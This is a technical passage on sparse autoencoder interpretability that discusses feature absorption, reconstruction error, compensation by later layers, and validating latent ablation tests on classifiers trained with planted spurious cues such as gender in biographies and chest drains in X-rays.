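In absorption, a general latent doesn't activate on some inputs because a more specific latent has taken over its role there. Chanin and colleagues give an example from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where latent 6510 activates on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085 activates on variants of "short".

Ablating latent 6510 on the word "short" would therefore change nothing, and an experimenter might conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter. But latent 1085 contains some of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine with a probe for that direction is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on the words it responds to. Latent 1085 therefore contributes about as much of the direction on "short" as latent 6510 does on those words.

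Chanin and colleagues ablated the latents on "short" and measured how far the correct letter's logit fell relative to the average logit of the other letters. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect almost disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from this latent before ablating it. The model was therefore using the part of the latent that represents the first letter.

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1. Two separate latents give a total activation of 2. One merged latent, with a decoder direction of length one halfway between them, produces the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The merged latent has a lower penalty, and since "short" always begins with S, the SAE loses no accuracy by using it.

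Similarly, an SAE might have a latent for four-engined aircraft that does not activate on photographs of 747s because a separate 747 latent already represents the engines. Ablating the general latent would then not change the classifier's output on those photographs, even if the classifier relied heavily on the number of engines.

To test for absorption, the experimenter can train a probe for the general feature and find images where the probe detects the feature but its latent is inactive. Ablating the other active latents on those images shows which ones the classifier uses instead. Removing only the probe's direction from each of those latents' contributions then shows how much of the effect comes from the general feature.

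The ablation step matters because a measure based only on similar directions can flag absorption that isn't there. *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, a blog post by kubadvorak, compares a direction-based measure with an ablation-based one. For capitalisation, the direction-based measure flagged absorption in 12% of cases, compared with 3% for random directions. The ablation-based measure flagged none in 727 cases on Gemma 2 2B and none in 273 on Gemma 2 9B. This is an informal result for one property. The ablation-based measure also requires a single dominant latent, so it would miss absorption shared among several latents.

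### Evidence in the reconstruction error

A classifier can also use evidence that no latent represents. When Leask and colleagues added certain latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, the reconstruction improved. Part of the smaller SAE's error therefore came from information that its latents did not represent at all, so that information could not be found by ranking them.

In the error-preserving form, the experimenter can measure this evidence by removing all the latents and keeping the error $e$. With an affine readout and a fixed rival, the error's contribution to the margin is

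$$c_e = (w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{rival}}) \cdot e$$

and the experimenter can compare it directly with the contributions of individual latents. If $c_e$ is 4 and the largest latent contributes 0.5, the test has missed the main source of evidence. Encoding the activation with a larger SAE may then show what the error contains.

In the masked-reconstruction form, evidence the SAE fails to capture appears only in the gap between the original margin and the reconstruction baseline. Lim and colleagues measured a 3.4-point loss of accuracy with every latent kept, which suggests that their SAE missed some of what CLIP used.

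Sharma's SAE left 0.22% of the variance unexplained. The typical error is therefore about 5% of the length of the activation's deviation from its mean, since $\sqrt{0.0022} \approx 0.047$. An error of that size could account for a large part of the margin only if it pointed mostly in the direction that separates the two classes.

### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can restore some of what an ablation removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer from a language model caused another attention layer to increase its effect. Some later layers that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If the same happened to a margin, a direct loss of 2 would appear as a drop of only 0.6.

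*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) concludes that self-repair makes ablation an unreliable measure of how much a component contributes. But the repair is usually incomplete, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate often leaves the same components at the top of the ranking. Ablation is therefore more useful for identifying important latents than for measuring concentration, which depends on the size of each drop.

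A small drop means something different if the compensation was already at work before the ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it usually was. In each of four language models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in these core neurons. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 left the signal unchanged, 0 set it midway between its values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 swapped those values.

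They measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the verdict at each dose. The contribution followed a roughly straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of the 81 later units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, so they opposed the core's signal and stopped when it disappeared; Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the units for their connection to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be different among other units.

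Suppose a latent adds 10 to a margin and another component subtracts 40% of whatever the latent adds, leaving a margin of 6. Removing the latent also removes the subtraction, so the margin falls to 0. The drop of 6 is smaller than the latent's direct contribution of 10, but it is the latent's full net effect on the margin.

A backup that switches on only after the ablation can produce the same drop. If the latent adds 10 to the margin, and the backup adds nothing until the latent is almost zero and then adds 4, the margin falls from 10 to 4. Here the drop of 6 understates how much the original prediction used the latent.

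Reducing the latent's activation in steps helps distinguish the two cases. At half activation, the margin with the counterweight is 3, halfway between 6 and 0. With the backup, it is 5 and falls by only 1 more when the latent is fully removed. A straight line in a plot of margin against activation therefore suggests a counterweight, while a bend suggests a backup, though other nonlinear layers can also bend the line.

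Freezing later layers tests for compensation more directly. The experimenter records what each layer added in the baseline run and holds those values fixed during the ablation. If the drop is larger with the layers frozen, they were compensating, and if it is smaller, they were passing on some of the latent's effect. To find a backup, the experimenter has to remove the original latents first and then rank the remaining ones again. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* points out that ablating a backup while the original cause is still active does not reveal it. Compensation probably does not explain Sharma's small drops, because the network has almost no layers after the SAE.

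### Latents that the ranking missed

Ranking latents by activation can put influential ones far down the list, as the comparisons with gradient rankings showed. Reading activations at only one position makes this worse. Guo and colleagues examined 548 single-latent ablations with a non-negligible estimated effect on a language model's answer. In 213 of them (39%), the latent was never active at the last token, so a ranking based on that token would score it zero.

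The drop can also be small because the latents were ablated at the wrong token position. Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because attention had already copied the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt. Ablating latents at the word then had little effect, even though the model still used the letter. Ablating latents at every position avoids this problem.

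An experimenter can check the ranking by continuing to ablate until no latents are left. If a margin of 10 barely changes over the first 20 removals and then falls by 7 at the 21st, the ranking may have put the most important latent in 21st place, or latent 21 may have been the last of a redundant group. To tell which, the experimenter can remove latent 21 while keeping all the others. The ranking was wrong if the margin still falls by about 7, but if it hardly moves, latent 21 mattered only because the rest of its group had already been removed.

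### Predictions that weaken gradually

Some ablation experiments find only a small drop in performance. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, removed the concepts that contributed most to CLIP's predictions on 100 ImageNet classes. They built these concepts, which aren't SAE latents, by taking CLIP's text vectors for 4,751 phrases, such as "a red head", and adjusting them until scores based on the concepts matched CLIP's predictions. The resulting code is dense, with an average of 490 concepts contributing noticeably to a prediction.

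| Concepts removed | Average fall in the class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0306 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.0816 | 9.9% |
| 5 | 0.1263 | 13.2% |
| 10 | 0.2256 | 16.9% |

Removing ten random concepts changed 1.4% of predictions. The top concepts clearly matter more than random ones, but the evidence is spread across concepts. Removing the sixth to tenth concepts lowered the score by about 0.020 each, almost two thirds as much as removing the first. Removing the first concept alone changed 5.9% of predictions, but this may be only because those images had very small margins.

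The concepts also overlap heavily. Their directions have an average pairwise cosine of 0.75, and the top concepts for the class "black swan" include "a swan", "a cygnet" and "a duck-like appearance". Removing "a swan" leaves much of the same evidence in the others, so the slow decline may be due more to the vocabulary than to CLIP. Grouping similar concepts and removing each group as a whole would test this.

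Ozdemir and colleagues also subtracted the concepts' contributions from the score of a separate model instead of altering CLIP's internal activations. The separate model agrees with CLIP's top choice on 92.9% of images. Their formula lowers the score of one class and doesn't specify what happens to the others. If the other scores stayed the same, the test would exaggerate the effect, because removing "feathers" from an image of a swan should also lower the scores of other birds.

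An informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B does use SAE latents. The model had to continue a repeated pattern by predicting "B" after seeing "A B", some other words and another "A". It succeeded about 58% of the time with the SAE in place. The experimenter ranked 16,000 latents by how much more active they were on these sequences than on similar ones without the pattern, then set the top ones to zero.

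| Latents removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 4.7 points |
| 25 | 8.9 points |
| 50 | 10.1 points |

Ablating the top five latents produced only about a quarter of the drop from ablating the top 50. With all 50 ablated, the model kept more than four fifths of its original accuracy. The skill could depend on hundreds of latents, but the latents were ranked only by activation, so the ranking may also have missed the important ones. Later layers could also have compensated for the ablation, since the SAE was at layer 12 of 26.

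The control doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Removing 50 random latents lowered accuracy by less than one point, but only 100 of the 16,000 latents are active at each position, so a random set of 50 would include an active one at only about a quarter of positions. Removing the top 50 latents from two retrained SAEs lowered accuracy by 18.8 and 12.2 points, so the skill looked least dependent on its top latents with the first SAE. Ranking the latents by gradient and repeating the removal on all three SAEs would show how much of the slow decline came from the original ranking.

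## Tests on classifiers whose reliance is known

Researchers can't check the conclusion of an ablation test on an ordinary classifier, because they don't know what the classifier actually relies on. They can instead train a classifier in a way that largely determines what it relies on, then check whether interventions on its latents lead to the correct conclusion.

### Building in a reliance

The usual method is to plant a spurious cue, which accompanies the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. If the cue is present on every training example of one class and on none of the other, training does not favor the intended evidence over the cue. Researchers then test the classifier on examples where the cue no longer matches the label, and its mistakes show whether it relies on the cue or the intended evidence.

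Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used photographs of birds pasted onto landscapes. In the 2,066 training images, landbirds always appeared over land and waterbirds always appeared over water. The test set showed each of 256 birds on both backgrounds. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the classifier handles worst. The image encoder DINOv2 reached 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with training that penalised the use of the background, so it was able to recognise the birds.

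A classifier that used only the background would have scored close to zero on the mismatched birds. This one scored 51.6%, so it probably used both the background and the bird. Planting a cue makes reliance likely, but researchers still have to measure how strongly the classifier relies on it.

Showing each bird on both backgrounds provides that measurement for individual images:

$$\Delta_{\text{cue}} = m(\text{matching background}) - m(\text{other background})$$

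If the classifier relies on the background through a few latents, ablating them should lower the margin by roughly this amount. The match won't be exact, because replacing water with land adds evidence for a landbird as well as removing evidence for a waterbird. A cue that is either present or absent, like a sticker, avoids this problem.

Fel and colleagues also trained pairs of classifiers to rely on different parts of the same photographs. For photographs of chain saws, one classifier was meant to rely on the saw and the other on the wood. Masking the saw lowered the first classifier's chain-saw logit by about 63%, and masking the wood raised it. Masking the wood lowered the second classifier's logit by about 75%, while masking the saw barely changed it. Both classifiers used the same frozen encoder, so an ablation test that identified the same top latents for both would be wrong about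 at least one of them. Fel and colleagues used an SAE's latents to specify the parts, so a fair test would need a different SAE.

### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. They planted gender as a cue by making every professor in the training data a man and every nurse a woman. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), removes latents that a person judges irrelevant to the classifier's task.

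Each classifier was a linear readout on the activations of a language model, either Pythia-70M or Gemma 2 2B, with the activations averaged over the words of the biography. For Gemma, many layers worked equally well on the training task, so Marks and colleagues chose the one whose classifier did worst on the balanced data, to leave the most room for improvement.

They estimated how much setting each latent to zero would change the log-probability of the correct label, using SAEs throughout each network. They computed the estimates using integrated gradients with ten steps, summed them over the words and averaged them over biographies. They then ranked the latents by estimated effect and kept only those with a large enough effect, which left 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

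The researchers then examined the texts that most activated each latent and the words it promoted. One latent was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", so they removed it. They kept another that was active on "nurse" and "RN". They judged 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents irrelevant to occupation and set those to zero. They then retrained the linear readout on the original, confounded biographies, with those latents still ablated.

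The table gives accuracy on the balanced data, in percent. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% on gender.

| | Pythia: occupation | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: occupation | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
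| Neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

These accuracies also show how often a classifier followed gender when gender and occupation pointed to different answers. Half of the test biographies have this conflict. On the other half, an answer is right for both labels or wrong for both, so that half cancels out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. If $G$ is the gender accuracy and $P$ the occupation accuracy, the share of conflicts in which the classifier followed gender is

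$$\tfrac{1}{2} + G - P$$

For Pythia, this share was about 76% originally, 16% after SHIFT and 9% after retraining. For Gemma, it was 64%, 26% and 7%. Ablating the chosen latents therefore removed most of the planted reliance. In Gemma, it also reduced accuracy on biographies where gender and occupation agreed from 99.6% to 77.5%, until retraining restored it.

Gender still predicted every label during retraining, so the new readout would have learned to use it again if the activations had still carried a strong gender signal. The new readout hardly used gender, which suggests that the ablated latents had carried nearly all of the easily usable gender information. The recovery in occupation accuracy is weaker evidence about the original classifier, because a retrained readout is a different classifier.

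Removing an equal number of random latents changed almost nothing, but few of those latents were likely to be active. Each Pythia SAE on the residual stream has 32,768 latents, and only 54 to 108 of them are active at a typical word.

Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with removing neurons. They could interpret essentially none of the neurons, so they gave up judging them by meaning and instead used the balanced data to find those most responsible for the classifier's gender accuracy. This gave the neurons an advantage over SHIFT. Removing them still worked much worse than SHIFT, and in Gemma it made the classifier slightly more reliant on gender. Marks and colleagues explain that the same neurons were also useful for recognising occupation. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since they replaced neurons with their averages but set latents to zero.

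The researchers also used the balanced data to choose latents from the same lists automatically. For Pythia, this gave the same occupation accuracy as the human choices (88.5%) but a lower worst-group accuracy (62.9% against 76.0%). For Gemma, it did slightly better than the human choices on both measures. So people judging latents by their meaning chose about as well as an automatic method that had data separating gender from occupation. But those people were the researchers who had planted the cue, so they knew what to look for.

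SHIFT is good evidence that a set of latents chosen by estimated effect and then by meaning can account for most of a known reliance. It doesn't validate ranking by activation alone, which Marks and colleagues never used to choose latents. It also doesn't show that effect ranking alone would have found the gender latents, since gender and occupation both predicted the training labels and the list included latents for both. SHIFT removed its 55 latents together, from several layers, so it provides only one point on an ablation curve.

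### Chest drains as a shortcut for collapsed lungs

Fel and colleagues tested a medical case. Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, which is clearly visible on an X-ray. A classifier can therefore learn to detect the drain instead of the pneumothorax. Their training set had 576 X-rays with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither. The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax (present or absent) and drain (present or absent).

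The classifier was a linear readout on the averaged output of RAD-DINO, a frozen encoder for chest X-rays. Fel and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 12,288 latents on the same output and kept the 120 latents whose peak activation best separated the two training classes. This ranking is based on correlation, so it cannot distinguish evidence of disease from evidence of a drain when the two always occur together.

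A language model then judged the latents, as people had done in SHIFT. Fel and colleagues showed it the five X-rays that most activated each latent, with the active regions highlighted. In one version of the instructions, they explained the problem with drains and asked whether the latent marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. They kept 24 latents from this version. In another version, they didn't mention drains and asked only whether the latent marked something other than evidence of pneumothorax. They kept 38 latents from these instructions, including 18 of the 24.

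They did not ablate these latents. They used them to score X-rays for the presence of the cue, paired high-scoring with low-scoring X-rays from the same class, and took the average difference between the paired activations as a direction $v$. They then trained a new readout with a penalty on using this direction. If the readout's score is $s(z) = w \cdot z + b$, where $z$ is the averaged activation, the simplest penalty is

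$$\lambda\,(w \cdot v)^2$$

When the penalty brings $w \cdot v$ to zero, removing the activation's component along $v$ no longer changes the trained classifier's score. The penalty doesn't measure how much this ablation would have reduced the original classifier's margin.

Ordinary training on the confounded X-rays reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same readout trained on balanced data. The penalties closed most of this gap when they used a direction based on human-verifiable drain labels, as did several older methods that erase a direction from the activations. With the latents chosen by the language model, some penalties matched or exceeded the balanced result, but only if they covered several directions, and penalising eight worked better than penalising one.

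The improvement over 33.3% is encouraging, but the evidence that the method exceeds balanced training is much weaker. With 25 patients in a group, an accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and averaging over three training runs doesn't reduce the error from having so few patients. The method also depended indirectly on drain labels, because Fel and colleagues paired X-rays from a set they had balanced for drains and chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on validation patients with known drain status. Another useful control would be to build the direction from 24 latents drawn at random from the same 120.

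The language model found 24 latents for what was meant to be one cue, which may be the most important finding for the ablation test. Some of these latents marked drains crossing different parts of the chest, so the SAE may have split the cue over several latents. The latents chosen without any mention of drains also included some for ECG leads, printed text and image borders, so the drain may not have been the only shortcut in the data.

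This setup would suit a direct test, because only averaging and a linear readout follow the SAE. An experimenter could calculate each latent's exact contribution to the original classifier's margin, ablate the latents that contribute most, and count how many of them the language model had marked as drains.

### Comparing latents with known attributes

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) created a set of known answers to test against without training a new model. They gave GPT-2 Small the name-completion task from Xu's experiment, in which Mary and John go to the store and the correct answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model uses three attributes of the sentence: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appeared first.

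A supervised dictionary, built from sentences with known attributes, has one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over sentences with that answer, minus the average over all sentences. Adding the three vectors that match a sentence's attributes to the overall average gives a reconstruction $\hat{a}$ of its activation $a$, as an SAE does. The supervised dictionary shows roughly how well an SAE could do if it had learned the right features.

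They tested whether each reconstruction was sufficient and necessary for the task. If $L$ is the average lead of the correct name over the repeated one, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation and $e = a - \hat{a}$ is the reconstruction error, the two scores are

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{L(\hat{a})}{L(a)}, \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|L(\bar{a} + e) - L(\bar{a})|}{|L(a) - L(\bar{a})|}$$

The necessity score tests whether the error contains useful evidence once the reconstruction is removed. The original lead was about 3.3. Suppose it falls to 0.3 when the model receives only the average activation, and to 0.9 when it receives the average plus the error. Adding the error then restores a fifth of the lost lead, so the necessity score is $1 - 0.6/3.0 = 0.8$.

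Standard SAEs trained on sentences from the task did well on both tests, while SAEs trained on general web text did not. Makelov and colleagues suggest this is because the task sentences were a better match. An experimenter who tests a classifier with an SAE trained on other data could therefore miss much of the relevant evidence.

These scores are computed by replacing or removing the whole reconstruction, so they are weak evidence about individual latents. An editing test by Makelov and colleagues is closer to the top-$k$ ablation. They changed one attribute of a sentence, such as the answer, by removing or adding at most two latents. They counted an edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same next word as it did with the activation from a sentence that really had the new attribute.

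Standard SAEs did much worse on this test than the supervised dictionary, and allowing more than two latents helped only slightly. TopK SAEs and gated SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary, especially when the search could use any active latent. Edits were less accurate when latents were chosen because their activity matched the attribute, which is another reason not to rank latents by activity alone.

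Makelov and colleagues also helped the TopK SAEs by allowing exactly three active latents, matching the three known attributes. With an ordinary classifier, the experimenter doesn't yet know the number of features and is trying to find it out.

An accurate edit can still mislead if a latent stands for a combination of attributes, like the "blue square" latent described earlier, because swapping that latent changes several attributes at once. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. The same measurement would be a sensible precaution for ablation.

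Edits made with a control SAE, whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, were much less accurate. But in a different set of tests, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs with partly random components scored 0.73 for causal editing, while fully trained ones scored 0.72. Each new test therefore needs its own random control.

### A latent in the right place that never activates

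A small simulated network shows that a latent can match a known feature and still have no effect when ablated. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, describes a network that compresses 32 artificial features into eight dimensions. Bal trained TopK SAEs on the eight-dimensional representations. The network represented 22 of the features well. Bal matched each of these to the latent with the most similar decoder direction, then ablated that latent on inputs containing only that feature.

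In the better of two SAEs, two of the 22 matched latents never activated when their feature was present, so ablating them had no effect, even though their decoder directions had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.999 with the features. In both cases, the network had stored two features in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned only one latent for the pair. That latent activated for one feature but could not become negative to represent the other.

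Bal reports that 17 of 22 matched latents never activated in a deliberately poor SAE. The abstract describes these as matches that passed the usual similarity threshold of 0.90, but the paper gives an average recovery rate of only 11% at that threshold for this type of SAE, so most of the 17 probably did not pass. When Bal retrained the SAE with stricter control over randomness, three of 18 matches above the threshold never activated. Neither figure is a reliable guide to how common the problem is in real classifiers.

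The example still suggests that experimenters who plant a cue should identify its latents by adding and removing the cue and observing which activations change, rather than only comparing decoder directions.

### Planting cues to validate the curve

None of these experiments tests whether an ablation curve can distinguish reliance on one feature from reliance on several. Researchers could check this directly by planting different numbers of cues and running the same test on each resulting classifier.

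The experimenter could train one classifier on aircraft photographs divided into two classes at random, with a small red square added to every photograph in one class. Because the classes are random, only the square helps to classify a new photograph. A second classifier's training photographs would have five different markers, which always appear together in one class. A third's would have a blue square that predicts the class and a red square that appears equally often in both classes. The third classifier's red-square latents may be very active, but ablating them should not change the margin.

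Before using an SAE, the experimenter has to find out which markers each classifier uses, since training with five markers may produce a classifier that uses only the easiest one. Five markers can be present or absent in 32 combinations, so it is practical to test them all on new photographs. Suppose the margin is 10 with every marker present and 0 with none. Three simple patterns are possible:

| Markers removed from the photograph | One marker used | Five markers that add up | Five markers, any one enough |
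|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | – | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | – | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | – | 0 | 0 |

If each marker had one latent and those latents ranked highest, the ablation curves would match these columns. The last column is the redundant case from the previous section, which requires nonlinear layers after the SAE.

A real SAE may not have one latent per marker. If it splits the red square across five latents that contribute 2 each, the ablation curve will match the curve for five markers whose contributions add up. The experimenter can tell these cases apart by removing markers from the photograph. Removing the red square would switch off all five of its latents, while removing one of the five separate markers would switch off only one latent.

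The test can also make a classifier that uses five markers look as if it relies on one feature. If training changes the encoder, its layers may combine the five markers into a single direction for "second class" before the layer where the SAE is applied. Removing one latent would then eliminate the whole margin. Testing SAEs at an early and a late layer would show where the markers merge. Freezing the encoder prevents training on the planted labels from merging them.

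If the SAE's training data contains only photographs in which the five markers appear together, the SAE is unlikely to learn separate latents for them. The experimenter should include photographs with every combination of markers, then repeat the test with photographs in which the markers are increasingly correlated. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) uses this approach for text, controlling how strongly voice, tense, sentiment and subject area are correlated in artificial sentences.

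Some markers may have no usable latent. On artificial data with known features, three of the four SAE types in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) easily found latents for known grammatical concepts, but those latents rarely affected the language model's output. The validation should therefore record separately whether the SAE has latents for a marker, whether the ranking finds them, and whether ablating them produces the expected drop, so that a failure can be traced to the part of the test that needs fixing.

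The person running the ablations shouldn't know which markers each classifier uses. They should use one group of classifiers to set the ranking method, the number of latents to remove and the rule for calling a prediction concentrated, then apply all three unchanged to another group. Each classifier needs its own training run, because testing one classifier on a thousand photographs still gives only one example of a known reliance. Even if the test correctly identified all of 20 one-marker classifiers, its error rate on such classifiers could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.
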